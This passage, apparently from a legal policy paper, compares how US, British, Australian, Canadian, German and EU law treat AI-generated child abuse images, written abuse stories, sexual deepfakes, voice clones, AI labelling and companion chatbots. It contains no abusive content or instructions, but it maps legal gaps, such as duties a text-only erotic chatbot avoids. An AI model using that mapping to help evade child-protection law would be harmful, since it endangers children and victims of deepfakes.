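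The Fifth Circuit reversed only Count 1, which was based on a simple black-and-white drawing of an adolescent girl alone, without violence or coercion. The court concluded that the drawing was not patently offensive. It upheld the other two drawing counts and every count about writing. The only item it found lawful was therefore a picture, whereas a rule that ranked pictures as more harmful than words would have suggested the opposite. Because Count 1 had carried 20 years of the 40-year sentence, the court sent the case back for resentencing.

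*Arthur* is still a weak guide to text with literary ambition. The judges described stories with graphic violence and almost nothing else, and complained that the two sides had barely argued about prurience or offensiveness. The trial judge had also wrongly excluded the only defence witness, a psychologist who wanted to compare the stories with recognised literature and discuss research on their clinical uses. Higginson thought the testimony could not have changed the verdict, but Judge Dennis, dissenting in part, was not persuaded and would have ordered a new trial.

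In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit took one paragraph to reject a constitutional challenge to a conviction over three anime images. The panel reasoned that the statute requires obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect whether the children are real or fictional. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent. Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the case. They argue that the law may not treat an obvious cartoon like a photograph or a realistic AI image, because nobody could think that a real person was involved. Accepting that argument would make realism matter in a way it does not under *Miller*, which allows a crude drawing to be as obscene as a convincing fake.

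### *United States v. Anderegg*

Steven Anderegg's case concerns the kind of realistic images that Congress expected to remain too expensive to make. According to the government, Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account and explained that he made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. They allege that he installed the program on his laptop and produced hundreds of photorealistic images. The government concedes that the charged images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one.

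Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee, writing for a unanimous panel, stressed that the court was deciding how section 1466A(b)(1) applied to Anderegg's possession at home, not whether the provision was valid in general.

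The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that prosecutors had conceded at the hearing that they would rely solely on possession in the home. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The judges found no such limit, because the decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

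The remaining question was whether obscene virtual images should lose the protection of the home, as photographs of real children had in *Osborne*. Under *Stanley*, compelling reasons might override that protection. But the government relied on grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real images and the difficulty of proof, all arguments the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The 2002 decision left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the judges found the same assertions in the government's new brief as in its brief in the earlier case. In a footnote in the text on LAW.co, they called their own look at the research on offenders inconclusive.

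One step in this reasoning is open to question, because the ban the Supreme Court considered in 2002 covered material that need not be obscene. The state ordinarily needs better reasons to ban protected speech than to ban obscenity, so arguments that failed then might have justified a ban on obscene images. The best answer is that *Stanley* protects possession at home even when the First Amendment does not protect the material itself, so the government still needs a compelling reason to intrude. An appeals court could hardly have concluded otherwise without departing from precedent, which the Supreme Court is freer to do.

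Anderegg still faces trial for production, distribution and transfer to a minor. His victory is narrow because anyone who generates an image at home both makes it and possesses it, and prosecutors can charge the making. The appeals court did not decide whether that charge is constitutional when someone makes an image privately. Courts also allow the government to punish receiving an image, which includes downloading it. *Stanley* therefore mainly protects owners when prosecutors cannot prove, or do not charge, how they got the material.

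Two of the three judges, Lee and Kolar, added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. They noted that AI-generated images can now pass for photographs, much as Justices Thomas and O'Connor had predicted in 2002. Such images take up investigators' time, and offenders may try to disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated images.

The concurrence also raised an argument the government had not made. Citing Sobel's article on deepfakes, it noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers train models on such material, a market for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones, and the reasoning of *Osborne* could apply again. Lee and Kolar said the record in Anderegg's case was insufficient to evaluate this argument.

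The argument seems strongest against someone who collects records of abuse to customise a model. It is weaker against someone who uses a finished model in private, which does not obviously lead anyone to gather more training data. Still, the argument rests on a possible connection to real victims that did not exist for the virtual images the Court considered in 2002.

Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, agrees that the decision shows a need for the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The usual 90-day period for asking the Court to hear the case ended on 23 November 2026, although a justice can extend it. No request to the Court or petition for rehearing appears to have become public by early December. For now the ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to the same possession provision in 2019,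 but that defendant challenged the provision as a whole rather than its application to possession at home, so the two decisions do not directly conflict.

### What decides a case

The table gives the position under the federal statutes in these cases. State laws may differ.

| Material | Production | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime, obscene or not | Crime, obscene or not | Crime, obscene or not |
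| Morphed image of an identifiable child | Within the federal ban; the Supreme Court left its validity open in 2002 | Same | Same |
| Virtual image without a real child | Crime if obscene | Crime if obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit, even if obscene |
| Drawing of an invented child | Crime if obscene | Crime if obscene | Probably protected by the same reasoning |
| Text | Outside section 1466A; section 1462 concerns transport and receipt | Crime if obscene | Protected under *Stanley*, even if obscene |

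The largest constitutional difference is between material that involves a real child and material that does not. Courts treat a photograph of a real child differently from a virtual image, even if the two look identical, but they apply the obscenity test to both photorealistic fakes and pencil drawings. Place matters only when no real child is involved. The emphasis on a real child's involvement fits Sobel's distinction between recording an event and depicting one.

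The federal definition of child pornography and section 1466A cover only visual depictions, so a developer who allows explicit writing but no images avoids the laws with the heaviest penalties. The writing can still be illegal, however, and the developer can't tell from the form of an output whether a court would find it obscene. In Arthur's case, a jury and an appeals court disagreed about whether one drawing was obscene.

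The distinction between real and invented children is clearer in principle, but it depends on facts that may not be visible in the image. Anderegg's alleged messages and the software on his laptop indicated where his pictures came from, and the government conceded that they showed no real child. An image that has passed between strangers may come with no such evidence. As synthetic images improve, courts may find it harder to tell whether a particular picture shows a real child, even if the law stays the same.

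## How other countries' criminal law treats images and writing about child abuse

In England, possessing a written story about the sexual abuse of a fictional child is normally not an offence. In New South Wales, Australia, it can carry a sentence of up to ten years in prison. American federal law punishes pictures more heavily than writing, but other democracies distinguish between the two differently or not at all. Material from a text-only chatbot could therefore be legal to possess in one country and a serious crime to possess in another.

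### Britain's tiers

British law ranks material by form more openly than most countries' laws do. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of anyone under 18, and Parliament extended it in 1994 to pseudo-photographs. A Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), quotes the definition of a pseudo-photograph as an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. Prosecutors must prove that the image is indecent, which is easier than proving obscenity, but they do not have to prove that the child exists. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing such an image and five years for possessing one.

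English courts count downloading an image of child abuse as making it, because the download creates a new copy. English law also has no equivalent of the American right to keep obscene material at home. Someone in England who privately generated realistic images of child abuse would therefore face a maximum sentence of ten years.

Since 2008 the 1978 Act has also covered tracings and other images derived from a photograph, even if they look nothing like one. A line drawing traced from an indecent photograph of a child therefore counts as a photograph, while an invented drawing that looks just like it belongs in a lower tier. This distinction depends on the causal link to a real scene that Walton thought distinctive of photographs, not on appearance.

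The lower tier consists of prohibited images, which section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 defines for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A drawing, cartoon or other non-photographic image falls into this tier if it is pornographic, is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and shows sexual content on a statutory list. The child may be imaginary. Possession carries up to three years in prison. Section 62 punishes only possession, so prosecutors generally charge people who publish such drawings under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which carries up to five years.

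The 1959 Act is also the main law on writing about child abuse in England and Wales. It punishes anyone who publishes material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience, but allows a defence that publication served the public good, for example through literary merit. It doesn't punish a reader for keeping a story. In a 2012 case about typed online conversations, the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene material to one person can count as publication. A private exchange can therefore be criminal, although it is unclear whether a company publishes a story when its chatbot writes one for a single user.

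One kind of text that is illegal to possess is advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 punishes possession of any item containing it, whether a document, a diagram or a video, with up to three years in prison. The offence depends on what the item helps people to do, so its form matters much less than it does for stories. The Home Office explains that the offence's definition of abuse left out pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, so someone could possess written guidance on generating such images without committing this offence, even though the images themselves were illegal.

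### The image-generator offence

Parliament addressed both the guidance and the software in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 75 extends the offence of possessing manuals to guidance about creating abuse images, and section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence for this offence is five years.

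The Act defines "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. That seems broad enough to cover a complete model, a small file that alters a model's behaviour, or a website that runs the model for its customers. According to the Home Office, making abuse images with a customised model was already illegal before the Act, but possessing or selling the model was legal. Offenders were selling such models at a significant profit.

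An image generator is illegal only if someone made or adapted it for use in creating abuse images, so a general-purpose model is not illegal merely because a user could misuse it. The Home Office says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. A person accused of possessing or supplying an illegal generator has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

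The offence covers only tools for making images, which in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can be indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs or prohibited images. Customising a language model to write abuse stories falls outside the offence, whatever the stories contain. But the Act covers things that facilitate the creation of images, so a text or code model that someone had adapted for that purpose would seem to qualify. Because the offence depends on the image that eventually results, it deals with text or code that is converted into images better than a rule about a model's own output would.

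Scotland has a narrower definition. Section 74 covers only tools for making indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, because section 62 of the 2009 Act does not extend to Scotland. A program adapted to make only cartoons could therefore be an illegal generator in England but fall outside the offence in Scotland. The Home Office factsheet omits this difference and gives one definition, which includes prohibited images, for the whole United Kingdom.

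None of these provisions took effect when the Act became law, and on 25 August 2026 the official text still marked sections 72 to 76 as prospective (not yet in force).

### A novel in Sydney

The New South Wales Crimes Act 1900 applies one definition of child abuse material to every form. It covers material that "depicts or describes" certain things in a way that reasonable people would find offensive in all the circumstances. These include sexual activity involving a person who is, appears to be or is implied to be a child. The word "describes" means the definition covers prose, and the Act defines "material" to include printed matter and data. A court must consider any literary, artistic or educational merit when it decides whether the material is offensive.

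In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), the Supreme Court of New South Wales upheld a conviction over cartoons based on *The Simpsons*, ruling that a fictional character could be a "person" under the law.

Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive for a Christian charity, wrote a 210-page erotic novel about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. She released it to 21 advance readers in March 2025. After a complaint, police searched her home and found 16 printed copies. Bolza's *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, reports her defence that the book showed role-play between adults. On 10 February 2026, the magistrate Bree Chisholm found her guilty of producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material (1News, *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds*, 2026).

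Chisholm reasoned that the description "creates the visual image in one's mind" of a man engaged in sexual activity with a young child (quoted by Bolza in *Christian erotic author wrote child abuse fiction*). This treats writing as a way of producing a picture, which helps explain why a character's stated age of 18 did not settle the case, since a reader might still imagine a much younger child. But any vivid description creates a mental image, so the remark does little to separate criminal fiction from a serious novel about abuse. Courts must use the statutory test of offensiveness to make that distinction.

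In April 2026 Chisholm sentenced Mastrosa to an 18-month community corrections order, served outside prison, and placed her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum for each offence was ten years in prison. Bolza reports the arguments on both sides in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*. The prosecutor said that the novel normalised abuse material and fuelled the market for child exploitation. Mastrosa's barrister said that she had set out to write an erotic book, that its characters were fictional, and that no risk remained because the copies had been destroyed. The United States Supreme Court rejected arguments similar to the prosecutor's in 2002, in a case about realistic pictures.

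Mastrosa appealed against her conviction and sentence. Her case was due before Parramatta District Court in June 2026, according to Bolza in *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*, but no outcome appears to be public. The verdict is weak authority on how far the law reaches into fiction, because a magistrate's decision does not bind other courts and the appeal may have changed the result. The wording of the statute is firmer evidence, and it plainly covers text.

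### Canada and *R v Sharpe*

Canada's Criminal Code also covers writing. Its 1993 law applied to pictures and to written material that advocated or counselled sexual crimes against people under 18. In 2005 Parliament added written material whose dominant characteristic is describing such crimes for a sexual purpose, and extended the law to audio recordings in the same way. The maximum sentences are now 14 years for making or distributing the material and 10 years for possessing it, whatever its form.

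In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether the ban on possession violated freedom of expression. Police had seized photographs and stories from Robin Sharpe, and two lower courts had found the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it but read in two exceptions, which means that courts must apply the statute as though Parliament had included them:

1. Written material or pictures that a person created alone and keeps solely for their own use.
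2. Visual recordings that a person made or appears in, if they show only lawful sexual activity and remain in private use.

Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the majority, held that the statute's word "person" includes imaginary people, so a drawing of an invented child could be illegal. The exception for self-created work removed private diaries and sketches from the ban. It protects writing and drawings on the same terms, and a person loses it by sharing either. The exception depends on who made the material and who has access to it, which is hard to apply when a commercial model generates it. A court might doubt that the user created the material "alone", especially if the company's servers kept a copy.

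The judges also required less evidence than their American counterparts did a year later, accepting a "reasoned apprehension of harm" rather than scientific proof that possession leads to abuse. Countries therefore disagree partly about how much a government must prove before it restricts expression, and two courts could reach opposite results even if they agreed on what the research shows about drawings and stories.

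Sharpe went back to trial, and in 2002 the judge convicted him of possessing the photographs but acquitted him over the stories. The judge found that the stories had artistic merit and did not advocate crimes. The 2005 amendments made such an acquittal harder, because prosecutors no longer had to show advocacy. But in 2020 a judge in Quebec acquitted the novelist Yvan Godbout over a passage in a horror novel and held that the amendments' wider definition of written material was unconstitutional. That ruling does not bind courts in other provinces, but it shows that Canada's ban on fiction is insecure.

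### The European Union's recast directive

The European Union sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own criminal law. The current rules, which date from 2011, cover material that visually depicts a child, or a person who appears to be a child, in sexually explicit conduct. They also cover "realistic images" of a child, so that synthetic pictures count, but they do not require any country to punish written stories.

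The 2011 directive lets countries exempt a person who makes realistic images solely for private use, on two conditions. There must be no risk that the images will spread, and the person must not have produced them using abuse material that depicts a real child or someone who appears to be one. The second condition could matter a great deal for generative models, because if a developer trained a model on photographs of abuse, a prosecutor could argue that its user had relied on such material, much as Judges Lee and Kolar suggested in the Anderegg case.

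On 22 June 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a revised directive. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) lists new offences of producing, possessing or disseminating instruction manuals for abuse, along with higher maximum penalties for several crimes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet, adds that countries will have to criminalise possession of AI-generated abuse material. That appears to narrow or end the option to exempt private use. Countries will also have to criminalise the design, adaptation, distribution and supply of AI systems built specifically to generate such material, much as the British offence does.

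The agreement still needed formal adoption when the EPP Group, the Parliament's largest political group, published *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*, apparently in November 2026. The group described the EU as "set to adopt" the law and said that the Civil Liberties Committee would endorse the deal that day. The full Parliament and the Council must also approve the text, and member states then need time to change their own laws.

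Some countries already go beyond the minimum. Germany's Criminal Code covers written abuse material as well as pictures. Distributing material that shows an actual or realistic event carries up to ten years in prison, compared with up to five years for other material. The ban on possession covers only material that shows actual or realistic events, so it is legal in Germany to possess an obvious cartoon that would be illegal to possess in England.

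### Principle or convention

Legislatures can disagree about where to draw a line and still have good reason to draw one, as they do with speed limits on similar roads. But the different treatment of cartoons within the United Kingdom seems to owe more to legal history than to principle. The same Act of Parliament covers cartoon generators in England but not in Scotland because it uses definitions from older statutes, apparently not because anyone concluded that cartoons do less harm in Scotland.

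The maximum sentences in the table only partly support the claim that nearly every country punishes realistic images most heavily, whatever it does about drawings and stories. A defender of the modality line could make this claim while accepting all the evidence above. Each entry gives the maximum prison terms in years for possession and distribution, in that order, separated by a slash.

| Place | Photograph or realistic image | Drawing of an invented child | Story |
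|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 5 / 10 | 3 / 5 if obscene | None / 5 if obscene |
| Germany | 5 / 10 | None / 5 | None / 5 |
| Canada | 10 / 14 | 10 / 14 | 10 / 14 |
| New South Wales | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

England, Germany and American federal law fit the reply. Canada and New South Wales set the same maximum for a story as for a photograph, and leave any distinction to the sentencing judge. Mastrosa's sentence was far below the maximum, but she also had only 21 readers and had co-operated with the police, so her case doesn't show how much the written form affected her sentence. A weaker version of the reply holds in all of these places. None sets a higher maximum for a drawing or story than for a realistic image, and all punish distributing realistic images.

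The countries did not reach that agreement independently, which makes it less impressive. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that all of them have joined, asks its members to criminalise material that "visually depicts" a child, including realistic images, but does not mention stories. Legislators were also responding for decades to a trade in photographs and films, so the penalties partly reflect the forms offenders used at the time.

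There are nevertheless good reasons to prioritise realistic images, which may be linked to real children and are central to police work. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026), up to 80 per cent of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with online providers' reports of images and videos. These reasons apply weakly or not at all to a story about an invented child, and they do not apply to an obvious cartoon. They therefore support a line between realistic images and everything else, whereas a text-only rule separates text from all images, including cartoons.

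Text about child abuse can still be illegal even when realistic images are given priority. A company that offers explicit writing in England, Canada and New South Wales needs to restrict stories about child abuse in at least two of those markets, even if its model never produces a picture.

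## Laws on sexual deepfakes, cloned voices, labels and chatbots

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems built to make realistic sexual pictures, videos or recordings of real people without their consent. The ban does not cover systems that write sexual stories about those people. Recent British and American laws on fake likenesses also focus on pictures or sound. Chatbot laws, by contrast, apply to written conversation and require companies to warn and protect users.

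### The European Union's new bans

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices it bans outright. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to simplify the Act did not mention sexual deepfakes. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026. By then xAI's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal by producing sexualised pictures of real women. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act and adds two bans. A large company that breaks either can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more, which is the highest level of fine under the Act.

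The first ban covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The European Parliament's press release on its final vote, *AI Act*, also lists images, videos and audio. "Similar material" is unlikely to include writing, because the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, describe realism as a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body, and exclude cartoons and physically impossible bodies. The phrase probably covers newer formats such as three-dimensional avatars.

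Because the consent has to cover making the material, a company can break the ban even if nobody publishes the result or believes it. That comes close to Kirkpatrick's view that a secret deepfake wrongs the person it shows. But the ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake of a colleague for his own use therefore seems to fall outside the ban, so national criminal law has to deal with him. Rigotti et al. (2025), in *Overlapping offences divergent logics*, explain that a 2024 directive on violence against women harmonises the crime of sharing intimate or manipulated material without consent. If the man never shares or threatens to share the fake, whether he commits a crime depends on his country's law.

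The second ban covers CSAM and takes its definitions from the European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. Only the definition concerning nudity might be argued to cover writing, because it refers to "any depiction" and omits the word "visually". But the definitions around it all concern pictures, and courts usually read the items in such a list together. A system that generates written abuse stories therefore almost certainly falls outside the ban, even in Germany, where distributing such stories is a crime.

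The revised directive could extend the ban to written instructions for abuse. *Ending child sexual abuse* (Gavrilova Nikolaeva, 2026) reports a maximum sentence of two years for the directive's new offences on abuse manuals. The ban would cover these manuals if the directive's final definition of abuse material includes them and the AI Act's reference carries over to that definition, but it would still not cover stories.

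A company that supplies an AI system breaks either ban if it intended the system to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without major technical changes and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples in the recitals include cleaner training data, refusal training, filters and controls on output. A company could comply by leaving out image and audio generation, but the regulation does not require that, and the recitals state that the ban should not stop companies from developing those abilities.

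Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A lawful system can therefore still produce some forbidden images, so the regulation doesn't require a bound on harm either. The required standard rises as safeguards improve, but it could stay low if attackers improve faster than defenders. The condition about major technical changes matters a great deal for open-weight models, because it probably exempts developers whose models could make such images only after someone else retrained them.

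Before lawmakers agreed on the final text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the deepfake ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The recitals partly address this concern by allowing medical simulations and virtual clothes-fitting with the person's consent, and edits that only change a picture's background or brightness.

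### Machine-readable marks and visible labels

Article 50 of the AI Act requires two kinds of labelling, which treat text differently. Under Article 50(2), companies that supply generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December.

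Text is harder to mark than pictures. A company can hide a signal among the millions of pixels in a photograph, but in plain text it has to put the signal in the choice of words, and a user can remove it by rewriting the passage. The Act requires marks to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", so marks on text will probably be weaker even though the Act covers both equally.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a discreet disclosure is enough. Deployers must disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they need no label if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial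 responsibility for it.

Suppose a newspaper uses AI to write an article about a politician's alleged bribe and to make a convincing video of him taking the money. If an editor checks both and the newspaper takes responsibility for them, the video needs a label but the article doesn't. The difference makes sense if readers judge an article by its publisher, while viewers trust a video partly because it looks like a recording. Habgood-Coote would object that a video's credibility depends on its publisher too. A label also does little about the humiliation a fake can cause even when nobody believes it.

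### Visual depictions and cloned voices in American law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers both genuine images and "digital forgeries", the Act's term for computer-made or altered images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove, among other conditions, that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor.

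The Act applies only to an "intimate visual depiction", so it does not cover a cloned voice or a written story. Since May 2026 it has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Removal can limit an image's spread, but many people may see it in 48 hours. The Act does not punish someone who makes a forgery and keeps it, and it places no general duty on the company whose model made the forgery.

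Tennessee protects voices more directly. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular individual, whether real or simulated. The Act allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly makes another person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation, and against anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce people's photographs, voices or likenesses without authorisation. It has exceptions for uses such as news reporting, criticism and satire.

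The Tennessee rule on tools is narrower than the European one. A general voice-cloning program has many authorised uses, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that unauthorised copying was its primary purpose, even if many users used it for that. Under the European test, it would also matter whether the company could foresee the misuse and what it did to prevent it. But the Tennessee law covers any unauthorised imitation of a person's voice, while the European ban covers only sexual material. Neither the rule on publishing nor the rule on tools stops a language model from writing a letter in a singer's style.

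### Britain's image generators and its gap for chatbots

The same 2026 Act that covers child-abuse generators also makes it an offence in Britain to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of "purported intimate images". Parliament aimed this offence at "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, was already an offence. Platforms must also remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, as in the United States.

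English law defines a purported intimate image as one that appears to be a photograph or film, which excludes sexual stories, obvious cartoons and sound recordings. A tool that clones a woman's voice to produce sexual audio could therefore be illegal under the European ban but not under the British generator offence. Both laws aim to protect people from sexual use of their likeness, so there seems to be no principled reason for the difference.

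Text matters in another way under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which imposes duties on online services to deal with illegal content. According to Osborne Clarke, the regulator Ofcom has confirmed that the Act does not apply to a chatbot if it meets three conditions:

1. Users can interact only with the chatbot, not with one another.
2. It does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
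3. It does not generate pornographic content.

The third condition favours writing, because the Act's duty to keep children away from pornography does not apply to pornographic content that consists only of text. A company could therefore offer a text-only erotic chatbot that meets the first two conditions and avoid both the illegal-content duties and the age checks. If it added explicit pictures, the age checks would apply. This is one of the clearest cases in which restricting output modality changes a company's legal duties, whether or not written pornography is safer for children.

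The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close much of this gap by extending the Online Safety Act's duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. They may do so to deal with illegal output and the use of AI to commit serious offences. As of June 2026, ministers had not yet written the detailed rules. The rules could cover text that amounts to a crime, such as a threat, but would not obviously cover lawful erotica or unhealthy attachment, because the power concerns illegality.

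### Laws about conversation itself

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition refers to a natural-language interface but not to pictures or a synthetic voice, so it fully covers text-only chatbots. The law excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A smart speaker can therefore be exempt even though it talks, because it doesn't build a relationship with the user.

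The operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When it knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

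Although this California law treats text as dangerous enough to need a suicide procedure, it regulates sexually explicit pictures more strictly than sexually explicit prose. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing "visual material" of sexually explicit conduct, or from directly telling the minor to engage in it. Neither half of that rule expressly covers written sexual role-play that stops short of telling the minor to engage in such conduct.

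New York has had a similar law on AI companions since November 2025. Article 50(1) of the European AI Act covers more systems but requires less. Companies must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. These rules depend on whether output is interactive or static, not on whether it is text or sound. They also require operators to take certain steps, but some users can still come to harm when an operator takes them all.

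### Whether text-only systems reduce a provider's liability

Companies that supply models may also be responsible for crimes their users commit. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this question under German law. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which someone uses a downloaded model to generate realistic child abuse images, then varied details such as the model's purpose, safeguards and method of release. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed the variations separately, then resolved their disagreements.

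They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that a person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, so the accused would be an individual, such as a chief executive, an independent developer or a researcher. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but showing that the person recognised the risk of abuse and accepted it can be enough. Weak or missing safeguards can be evidence of that acceptance. Up-to-date safeguards make a conviction unlikely if they reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates.

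When the law assesses a model's safeguards depends on how the model reaches its users. If people download it, the safeguards must be up to date at each download, not when the developer first released the model. A researcher who leaves an old model in a permanent archive could therefore face more legal risk each year. If a company hosts the model, the test applies again at every request, so the company has a continuing duty but also the means to meet it. Terms of use that forbid abuse images offer no immunity, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that prosecutors might even use them to prove that the provider foresaw the danger. This could discourage companies from stating a sensible rule.

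Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider a model limited to artistic images, the closest case in their analysis to a text-only service. In Germany, a user who makes an unrealistic image and doesn't intend to spread it commits no offence, so there is no crime for the provider to aid. But the provider may be liable if the user does plan to distribute the image, and it generally cannot know what each user intends. They therefore deny that restricting a model to artistic images creates a safe harbour.

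Their scenarios involve only images, but the same reasoning should apply to writing, because German law also permits private possession of abuse stories and punishes their distribution. If so, limiting a system to text would reduce a provider's legal exposure without ending it. The reduction would probably be smaller in New South Wales, where making or possessing such a story can itself be a crime. This reasoning remains untested. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider anywhere, and other experts might read the statutes differently. To show that the risk is serious, they cite as a precedent a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached abuse material through the internet provider. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year.

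A text-only design protects a company even less against civil claims about conversation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son exchanged messages with its characters for months and then killed himself. Her claims concerned the product's design and its effect on a child, so the absence of pictures was not a defense. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

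### Why likeness laws leave writing out

| Law | Output it names | Does it reach text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on intimate material | Realistic images, video and audio | Almost certainly not |
| EU ban on CSAM | Mainly visual material | Almost certainly not |
| EU machine-readable marking | Audio, images, video and text | Yes |
| EU visible disclosure | Deepfakes and some published text | Only some text on public matters |
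| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Visual depictions | No |
| Tennessee rules on publishing and tools | Photographs, voices and likenesses | No |
| British intimate-image generator offence | Images that look like photographs or film | No |
| California's SB 243 | Conversation with a companion | Yes |

Laws that protect a person's likeness cover pictures or sound, because these can reproduce a face, body or voice. Chatbot laws that protect users apply to a kind of interaction and impose duties of care. A company that removes images and audio therefore avoids most likeness laws but is still subject to the chatbot laws, including SB 243 if its chatbot can sustain a relationship.

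Free speech is the main reason to leave writing out of the likeness laws. Their central rule is consent, and requiring consent for writing would let people veto what others say about them. In 1998 the independent counsel Kenneth Starr described President Clinton's sexual conduct in explicit detail in a report to Congress, without Clinton's consent. A consent rule would also obstruct biographers, satirists and people who write about abuse they suffered. The European Union defends its ban as "closely tailored" partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. In the United States, a broad ban on sexual writing about real people would probably fail in court, given the First Amendment protection that Sobel describes.

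Critics can fairly reply that this leaves some victims without a remedy, such as a pupil whose classmates circulate a sexual story about her. Defamation law is a poor fit if the story is plainly fiction, and harassment law often requires repeated conduct. This gap matters more now that a chatbot can produce a hundred versions in an afternoon than it did when someone had to write the story themselves.

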